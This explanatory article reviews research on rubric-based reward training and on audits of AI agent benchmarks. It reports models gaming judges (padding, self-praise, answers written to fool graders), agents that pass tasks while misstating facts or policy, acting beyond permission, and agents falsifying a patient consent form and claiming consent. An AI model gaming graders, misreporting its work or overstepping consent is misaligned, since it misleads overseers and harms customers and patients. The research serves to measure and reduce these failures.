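A developer can also ask the judge for a single mark from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing weights, but the marks can be inconsistent. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had one model write eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts and a 30-billion-parameter judge mark every answer 16 times. They measured consistency with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the judge ranks the answers in the same order every time and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.614, well below the 0.9 they consider consistent enough for stable training. Some of this inconsistency may be harmless, since eight answers from one model can be almost equally good.

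Their remedy treats a mark out of ten as a series of pass-or-fail scores, such as "at least 1" and "at least 2". It calculates a separate advantage for each threshold and adds them up. If the judge wavers between 6 and 7, only the result for "at least 7" changes. The average score on three benchmarks was 0.481, a small gain over the 0.469 from ordinary group-relative training.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the rubric but give one overall mark. The judge can then treat a dangerous dose as more serious than its listed weight suggests. But a developer can't see how the judge reached the mark, whereas marking each criterion separately and adding up the results shows which ones an answer missed.

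### PaperBench and HealthBench

Some benchmarks use rubrics written by experts. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. Each rubric is a tree that divides the paper's contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 requirements, which the judge marks as pass or fail. The score for each larger requirement is the weighted average of the scores below it.

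The requirements at the ends of the tree cover whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. Matching results alone would define a successful replication, but Starace and colleagues included the other two kinds of requirement so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. In April 2025, the best agent they tested averaged 21.0%.

An agent can score above 50% for replicating a paper without replicating any of its results. Suppose a paper has two experiments, and the first has twice the weight of the second. The agent writes and runs correct code for the first, but its results don't match the paper's. For the second, it writes correct code that never runs. If writing the code, running it and matching the results count equally, the experiments score 2/3 and 1/3, and the whole attempt scores 56%.

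Credit for code that looks correct is also a weak guide to credit on the rest of the benchmark. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version that grades only the code. For OpenAI's o1, scores on that version and the full benchmark had a correlation of 0.48.

Grading one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours, while a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini costs about $66 per attempt. Starace and colleagues used F1, a score that is 1 when every verdict matches, to measure how well this judge agreed with human experts. The judge scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing.

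The remaining errors can matter less when a rubric has more criteria. Suppose a judge gets 16% of its verdicts wrong, and the errors are independent and equally likely to raise or lower the score. They would typically move the score by about 2 percentage points on a rubric with about 416 equally weighted criteria, the average for PaperBench, and by about 15 points on one with 7 or 8, as in the medical rubrics.

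HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 physician-written criteria, which cover qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and communication. Mahmoud and colleagues tested model judges on a separate set of medical and scientific answers, with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. Three leading models had F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.81, which the researchers say is within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench. A judge is unlikely to agree with experts much more often than the experts agree with each other.

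### What training on rubrics achieved

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., ICLR 2026) compared several ways of producing the reward for group-relative training of a 7-billion-parameter model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the best one, the judge gave a single overall mark guided by the rubric. Compared with using a judge with no rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

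A further experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
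| Model-written rubric, made with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer improved the score almost as much as giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. The best rubric led to a score 4.2 points, or about 13%, higher than showing the judge a reference answer did, which is a fairer estimate of what rubrics add than the headline 31%. The table also suggests that models can write rubrics for this purpose about as well as people can, if they have good answers to work from.

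Another weakness of the headline HealthBench result is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in training and graded the test. A model that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would have scored well on both. Still, training on rubrics can improve more than the rubric score. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reassuring, since multiple-choice questions leave little for a judge to decide. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues) also reports gains on four mathematics and science tests after training an 8-billion-parameter model on rubrics drawn from technical documents.

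### Credit that better judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues studied how much of the improvement in a rubric score is real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model). A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers to test questions but played no part in the training.

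Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so the count probably misses some errors. They weighted each credit by the importance of its criterion.

| Field and training judge | Share of new credit that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
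| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21% throughout |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28% throughout |

These percentages describe newly awarded credit, not the whole score. They can rise because gaming becomes more common or genuine improvements become rarer. Either would make further training less worthwhile. The share rose by about the same amount when the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters under the weak judge, so a more capable model didn't avoid the problem.

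HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provided an independent check. In training with the weak judge, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. In training with the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the model, but the improvement stopped before training ended.

On a fixed set of medical answers marked by experts, the weak judge had an F1 score of 0.76 and the strong judge 0.80, but in training the weak judge awarded about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. Training makes the answers that trigger a judge's errors more common, so developers can't choose a judge for training based only on how well it agrees with experts.

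### Three recurrent errors

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. They found three errors of roughly equal frequency:

- **Crediting part of a requirement (36.0%).** A criterion might require the right dose and a warning about side effects, but the judge gives credit for the dose alone.
- **Filling in what the answer leaves out (34.6%).** An answer might recommend a small first dose without giving a reason. The judge can guess the reason, so it credits the answer with an explanation.
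- **Accepting something merely related (29.4%).** One criterion requires the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A judge making this error might accept a general remark about blood changes in pregnancy.

The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges. The instructions already required the judges to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to be enough. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should help with the first error, since the judge would have to score each part separately, but it wouldn't stop a judge from filling in a missing explanation.

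### Stopping earlier and dropping criteria

One remedy is to stop training before the gaming outweighs the improvement. The training judge's score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how much less likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

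In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead change the reward by removing a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. They score all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable, and make a new selection the next time the question comes up. This is meant to keep a model from depending on one easy trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, because the criterion that rewards the trick is often missing.

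Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 4 points spread over four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer loses its whole lead half the time, while the second does so only one time in 16. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues regard this as an intuition rather than an established explanation.

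They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the models' answers to different sets of questions. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for their 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
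| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping half the criteria (dropout) raised scores late in training by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it barely changed the best scores. The ordinary method's best score was still higher than dropout's average late in training, by 10 points in science. A best score is partly luck because it is the highest of many checks, but luck is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A developer who can run occasional checks with a strong judge would therefore gain more by stopping training at the right time than by adding dropout and continuing.

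Dropout also left most of the wrong credit in place. In medicine, the training judge wrongly credited 40.4% of criteria without dropout and 37.2% with half the criteria dropped. In science, the share fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. The smallest model gained nothing in medicine when half the criteria were dropped. On the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none.

Part of the difficulty is that some criteria in a rubric overlap. If two criteria reward the same trick and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's scores in both fields at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts lowered the late medical score to 27.0%, perhaps because these included criteria the model was learning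 to game.

### Checking criteria with code

A program can check some criteria more reliably than a model judge can. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLR3, a method that uses this approach for questions about images. A language model finds the relevant value in an answer, such as a time or a number, and code compares it with the correct one. The language model can't see the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. A model judge handles the criteria that code can't check. Code could check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train the judge.

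In the bicarbonate example, a program could confirm that the recommended dose was 150 mEq, but not that the explanation made sense. The method should therefore help less when most of the marks are for explanations.

RLR3 also rescales the scores on each criterion separately within a group of attempts. Suppose three attempts to copy a text get similarity scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91. In a weighted sum these would count as almost equal, although the third attempt has far more errors than the first. If all three scores are above the pass mark, the method stretches them to 1, 0.75 and 0.5. When every attempt fails a criterion, the method never stretches their scores to full marks.

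Finally, RLR3 treats essential criteria as gates, so an answer that fails any one of them scores zero. In the bicarbonate rubric, the formula and the dose are both essential. Answer A would score zero for its dangerous dose, but so would answer B, which gives safe advice and only omits the formula. Gates make it more important for the rubric's writer to label criteria correctly.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three collections of questions and compared RLR3 with a reward for the final answer alone. RLR3 raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points. The comparison replaced the whole reward, so these gains don't show how much each part of RLR3 contributed.

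In a separate test of the value of checking with code, the researchers wrote 1,000 faulty answers and recorded how often the scoring system gave them undeserved credit.

| Type of faulty answer | With code checks | Without code checks |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

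Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% with or without the code checks, so a developer who tested only those answers would have seen no benefit. The checks reduced every type of error, but answers written to fool the judge still earned undeserved credit 18% of the time. This is probably because a language model still has to find the value before code can check it, and it can return a value that isn't in the answer.

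### Judges with a known bias

Gaming is hard to study when nobody knows the judge's weaknesses. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give the judge a known weakness. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score if the answer has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout, a blessing or praise for itself. The researchers can then track the bonus and the ordinary score separately.

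A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, and did so sooner when the feature was already common in good answers. In the instruction-following runs, the favoured words were about as common in good answers as in others, and the model began exploiting the bonus around step 116. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in others, and the model didn't begin to exploit it until about step 478. Ordinary training had probably been discouraging self-praise until then.

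The model took longest to exploit the bonus for self-praise, which also lowered its HealthBench score the most. It scored 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without a bonus, but only 36.1% after training with the self-praise bonus. With the bonuses for favoured words and blessings, it scored 44.4% and 43.2% respectively. A short trial run could therefore miss a judge's most harmful bias.

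Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for gaming in training records without being told which bias they had added. Its estimates of when gaming began fell within the expected range in four of the six runs and missed it by 5 and 6 steps in the other two. All six runs involved gaming, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. CHERRL lets developers test a detector or a remedy against a known bias, but it doesn't repair the judge.

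### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having their panel compare the original medical model with the version trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them. The same three models judged both times, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

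The panel's ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should include, such as facts and disclaimers, and 8.6% on things it should avoid, such as errors. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

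Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to ten criteria, nine for mentioning particular facts and one for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer that mentions three of the facts scores 0.4. A long answer that mentions eight and makes two false statements scores 0.8. The judge has marked both correctly, but a patient might be better off with the short answer.

The panel's preference for the original model isn't conclusive either. The panel had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance and to pay special attention to false claims, so it was in effect using a general rubric of its own. It also rated factual correctness by counting errors, which penalizes longer answers. Answers that met more of the criteria for what to include contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The loss of relevance is harder to excuse than the additional errors.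 Whether a longer answer with more facts and more errors is worse depends on the reader, and patients and physicians didn't compare the two models in the study.

The strong judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points under the strong judge and 2.26 under the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. Even in the best case, which was science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

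### Repairing the rubric

The obvious fix is to add penalties for errors, padding and irrelevant material, but the only direct evidence here is discouraging. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfalls (criteria that penalize mistakes) from their model-written rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest the pitfalls didn't help because models are poor at predicting which mistakes another model will make. But about 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is also on things to include, so the test may have missed some of the benefit of penalties.

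Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding specific penalties or updating the rubric during training, but they tested none of these. Updating the rubric lets developers respond to what the model has started to do, which they can't do if they write every penalty in advance. For example, if answers have tripled in length, they can add a penalty for padding.

They first have to notice the problem, which neither the rubric score nor a stronger judge using the same rubric would reveal. Comparing answers from before and after training can reveal it, if the comparison doesn't use the rubric. People should make some of these comparisons, since model judges may share the same blind spots. The comparisons are safer as a check than as part of the reward, because a model trained on them would learn to exploit their weaknesses too.

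## Does a pass mean the work was done well?

Tests, like rubrics, can leave out something that matters. Several research groups have measured how much flawed work gets a pass by re-examining work that had already passed. They checked whether a project could use the code in programming tasks, and whether the agent had followed the rules while reaching the right result in customer service and similar office work.

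### Fifteen submissions, none ready to merge

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an early comparison in its *Research Update* in August 2025. It tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The developers had written tests for their own solutions, which the agent never saw. It passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts.

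METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. They judged that none could be merged (accepted into the project's main code) without substantial extra work.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing submissions were fit to merge, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of those four were. The review is more informative about what was wrong with the submissions.

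| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Submissions that passed did much better than the rest on the first fault, the one the tests were meant to catch. They did about as badly as the rest on the other faults, although four submissions give only a rough idea.

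In one task, an agent had to write a function that cuts a section out of text without splitting emoji, some of which consist of several characters. METR judged that the agent's function behaved identically to the human-written one. But the agent had ignored a function in the project that already did part of the job, added unnecessary checks, and failed to supply adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

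The four passing submissions needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the average time people had taken to do the tasks. These are rough estimates by reviewers who hadn't written the original code. They still suggest that "not mergeable" is as coarse a verdict as "passed", because a developer who gets a working function and spends half an hour tidying it up has saved time.

The specification may also be partly to blame. The agent's instructions required it to run the project's formatting checks and include any test code it had used, but they didn't mention documentation. An experienced contributor would know that these projects expect it. METR points out that many smaller projects don't have such high standards.

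### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026 METR reported a much larger study. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, from three projects. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

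Reviewers can also reject good work, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

For example, suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers would accept its patches on 24%, a gap of 36 percentage points. Dividing 24% by 0.68 gives about 35%, which narrows the gap to 25 points. The actual average gap was 34.9 points before this correction and 24.2 points after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

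The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good patches from models as often as good patches from people, and that they never accept a bad one. It also relies on only 47 human patches, so their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. In the example, the corrected gap could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points, so the baseline is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

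The maintainers who reviewed the patches may have recognised some of the human ones, which would raise the 68% and make the models look worse by comparison. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any, and this favoured the models.

Maintainers might have been rejecting nearly finished work over trifles, so METR had them rate how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them reached 80% or more. METR then gave a generous form of partial credit by counting any passing patch rated above 80% as a success, but the models' corrected scores were still only about half of their test scores.

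### Why passing patches were turned down

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem, which means the tests had missed a fault in what the code did.

The reasons differed between models in ways the tests didn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also wrote more passing patches with faults in their core function. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked about equal on tests, contributing 60, 61 and 63 passing patches. Yet Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code than Opus 4, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

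Maintainers' acceptance rate also appeared to be rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR treats this as weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when the comparison included only models that led the field at release. The trend was reversed in one of the three projects.

METR limits what it concludes about the models' abilities. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The study therefore measures the quality of passing first drafts, and a team that reviews such drafts and sends them back for revision could end up with much better code.

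### Tests that reject good work

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject, and used the 31 failing patches to check this assumption. They covered 27 issues, and a valid patch had failed the tests on only one of them. Because the sample is small, the true share of issues where this happens could be as high as about 19%.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives a reason to doubt the assumption. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The two findings can both be true, because a test that would reject some correct solutions may still have given the right result for the particular patch it was run on.

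If the tests rejected more good patches than METR assumed, the models' overall acceptance rates should be higher. But the estimate that maintainers would turn down about half of the passing patches would not change, because it covers only those patches.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and later audited that too. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

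Most of the faults make a failure hard to interpret. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some instructions omit a requirement or mislead the model. A pass is hard to trust when the test checks too little, because incomplete work can get through. The engineers chose this fault as the main problem for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%.

Models passed broken tasks on this benchmark as well as sound ones. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 passes, in eight months. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of those passes must have come from broken tasks. A model could pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement, by remembering the original fix, or because the tests were too weak to detect what was missing.

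### Right result, broken rules

Cao and colleagues audited τ-bench's customer service tasks by comparing what the agent read, said and did with each other and with the company's policy. The examples in the table all come from airline tasks on which the agent earned full marks.

| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | What the agent read and what it told the customer | The records show an 11 PM departure, and the agent says 5 PM |
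| Policy faithfulness | The policy and what the agent said about it | The agent describes a 48-hour free cancellation period that doesn't exist |
| Policy compliance | The policy and what the agent did | The agent changes a flight's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said it would do and what it did | The customer agrees to a transfer, and the agent never makes it |

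Two further checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered every question. All six acted as gates.

| Model and tasks | Successes that failed a check | pass^4 without gates | pass^4 with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 38% | 28% | 6% |
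| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The fall in pass^4 is especially steep because all four attempts must now be free of violations. With the gates applied, Kimi-K2-Thinking is ahead of Mistral-Large-3 on single attempts at the retail tasks, but neither model completed more than about one in 25 of those tasks properly on all four attempts.

The models also broke rules in different ways. Most of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations on the airline tasks were misstatements of policy or actions that the policy didn't allow. Mistral-Large-3 more often got facts wrong, for example quoting a total of $282 instead of $542. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action, got the customer's agreement and then didn't carry it out. A company could guard against each of these differently, but it couldn't tell from the pass rate alone which safeguard to build.

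### A judge that was also a contestant

GPT-5 judged the runs in this audit and was also one of the three models tested, so it might have judged its own runs too leniently or the other models' runs too harshly. To test this, Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that had earned full marks but failed a check. They confirmed a violation in 94% to 95% of each model's flagged runs, so harsh judging can explain very little of the result.

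Leniency is harder to rule out, because reading the flagged runs can't reveal violations that the judge missed. GPT-5 may have missed more of its own violations than of the other models'. If so, its 27% is too low and its lead over them is exaggerated.

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the violations. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a ticket that can't be canceled or changed under the airline's policy. GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered to book her a new flight, which the policy allows. She chose one and confirmed, but the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 couldn't book it.

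The run earned full marks because the database was unchanged, but it failed the execution check because the agent hadn't made the booking it had offered. If the conversation had continued and the agent had booked the flight, its score would have dropped to zero, because the benchmark's designers had expected only a refusal and treated any change to the database as a failure. Yet the task's written criteria only required the agent to leave the original reservation alone, so the booking would have been allowed. The pass, the failed check and the potential zero were all misleading. Cao and colleagues describe such cases as few.

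### Counting violations and weighing them

A single failed check disqualifies a run, however minor the lapse. Charging a customer $209 after agreeing on $69 counts the same as transferring a customer to a colleague before answering a question. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by the risk they pose.

A second audit shows the problem more clearly. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) audited 424 runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, using their tool AgentPex. The tool uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions, and model judges then check the record of each run against those rules. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs where Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks.

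Most of the violations were trivial. Across all of Claude's runs, successful or not, 449 of the 723 violations broke a rule against writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. Another 11 were cases where the agent did a sum itself instead of using the calculator tool. One of these sums was $248 + $259 = $507, which is correct. So the share of successful runs with a violation that would matter to a customer or manager could be far below 83%.

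A comparison between the three models shows how the trivial violations can hide the serious ones.

| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message and tool use combined | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Required identity check skipped | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Score for following the required workflow | 59.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 |
| Overall score | 57.6 | 62.6 | 62.9 |

OpenAI's o4-mini was the only model that changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity, yet it scored highest both for following the required workflow and overall. Claude had the lowest overall score, probably in good part because it talked while using tools. A company that chose an agent by these totals might pick the one most likely to change an account for an impostor.

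The tool can also count one mistake twice, because the model that extracts the rules may put the same instruction on two lists. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers would learn to ignore all reports if too many were minor, and they recommend sorting violations by severity. In their small check of the judges, people reviewed 13 reported violations and found that all were real.

With a stricter definition of a violation, the measured rate is much lower. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used a program to check successful runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks against clauses of the airline's policy written as code. In one set of runs, 1 of 152 successes (about 1%) broke a clause, and in another, 10 of 189 (about 5%) did. Cao and colleagues found rates of 27% to 78% on the airline and retail tasks of the earlier benchmark.

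Some of that difference comes from the use of different agents, and some from the choice of rules. Yu's program checked the agent's actions, such as changing a booking without the customer's confirmation. It didn't check whether the agent told the truth about a departure time or a refund rule, and false statements made up a large part of what Cao and colleagues found. Both results can be accurate, because an agent may rarely take a forbidden action and still mislead customers often.

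### Newer models

The models in these audits date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. Nobody appears to have exactly repeated METR's review or the τ-bench audit with the leading models of late 2026, but two newer benchmarks come close.

For procedure, the closest example is *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a benchmark for agents that help patients obtain care. It has 47 simulated cases, built from real ones that professional patient advocates had reviewed. In a typical case, the agent must find out which insurer pays for a walker, obtain a prescription and place the order. It must also have the patient's permission before sharing records and confirm each fact with a reliable source before using it.

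A program checks each action as the agent takes it, so no model judge affects the grade. That removes the main objection to the earlier audits, but the grade leaves out 134 rules of conduct that a program can't check because they need judgement.

Vasudevan and colleagues tested 14 models, with three runs per case. The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921 (28%).

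| Model | All outcomes achieved | All outcomes achieved and no rule broken | Share of successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 48.9% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 14% |

Claude Opus 5 led by more than 15 points when runs were scored on outcomes alone, but only tied for first when the score also counted whether they followed the rules. With 47 cases, the margins of error are wide, and the benchmark can't reliably separate the top six models on the stricter measure. The evidence is stronger that passes were least trustworthy on the hardest cases. Successful runs broke a rule 11% of the time on the easiest group of cases and 45% of the time on the hardest.

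The most common rule violation was sharing a patient's information without consent. In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter had allowed the agent to contact his doctor's office. The consent form had a box stating that he had reviewed when the permission would end and how to withdraw it, and Opus 5 ticked it without asking him. It then booked an appointment at a different clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and claimed that he had consented. In this case, 16 runs by various models achieved every outcome, and all 16 falsified the same form.

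When Vasudevan and colleagues compared a valid and an invalid success by the same model on the same case, the invalid one took six more steps on average. This suggests that the agents weren't breaking rules to save effort, as the quick agent in the refund task seems to. Ignorance of the rules wasn't the main cause either. Agents read a guide to obtaining consent in 76% of runs, and 29% of those runs still included an action without permission, compared with 39% of runs in which they hadn't read it. The violations also tended to recur when the same model tried the same case again, so a developer can't remove them by running the agent several times and keeping a run that succeeds.

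For code, the nearest equivalent is a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers wrote the benchmark's criteria based on what they would require before merging. Criteria that would block a merge act as gates on a weighted rubric score.

One of its tasks asks for a helper function that prints every warning to the right place. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical to a correct solution's, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass it. But if someone later changed the helper to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, and Opus 4.8 consistently failed it.

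Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reports scores for newer models, including 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. The same models scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.5% on the previous version. The new version has 43% more blocking criteria, including some that require thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug wherever it occurs. It also has larger tasks, so stricter standards are only part of the reason for the drop.

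These scores show that even the best models of late 2026 often fall short of what maintainers want. They don't measure how often a patch that passes ordinary tests would be unfit to merge, because code can score zero either because it doesn't work or because it works but is badly made. Cognition also sells coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in which weaknesses a benchmark highlights.

### What passing did tell the reviewers

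A pass still has some value, because in METR's larger study passing was close to necessary for good work, though far from sufficient. Maintainers would have accepted between a third and a half of the patches that passed, before the correction for the maintainers' inconsistency. Among patches that failed, they found acceptable ones for only one issue in 27.

Outcome and conduct were also related in customer service. AgentPex's judges gave runs with the right outcome an average of 70.2 for following the rules on responses, and runs with the wrong outcome 56.9. But the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and a cut-off of 65 would have caught only 48% of the runs with a wrong outcome, so neither measure can replace the other.

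A pass therefore confirmed roughly what the tests checked. For code, it was good but imperfect evidence that the main function worked, and poor evidence that the code was well made. For customer service, it showed that the records ended in the expected state, but not whether the agent had told the truth or had permission to act.

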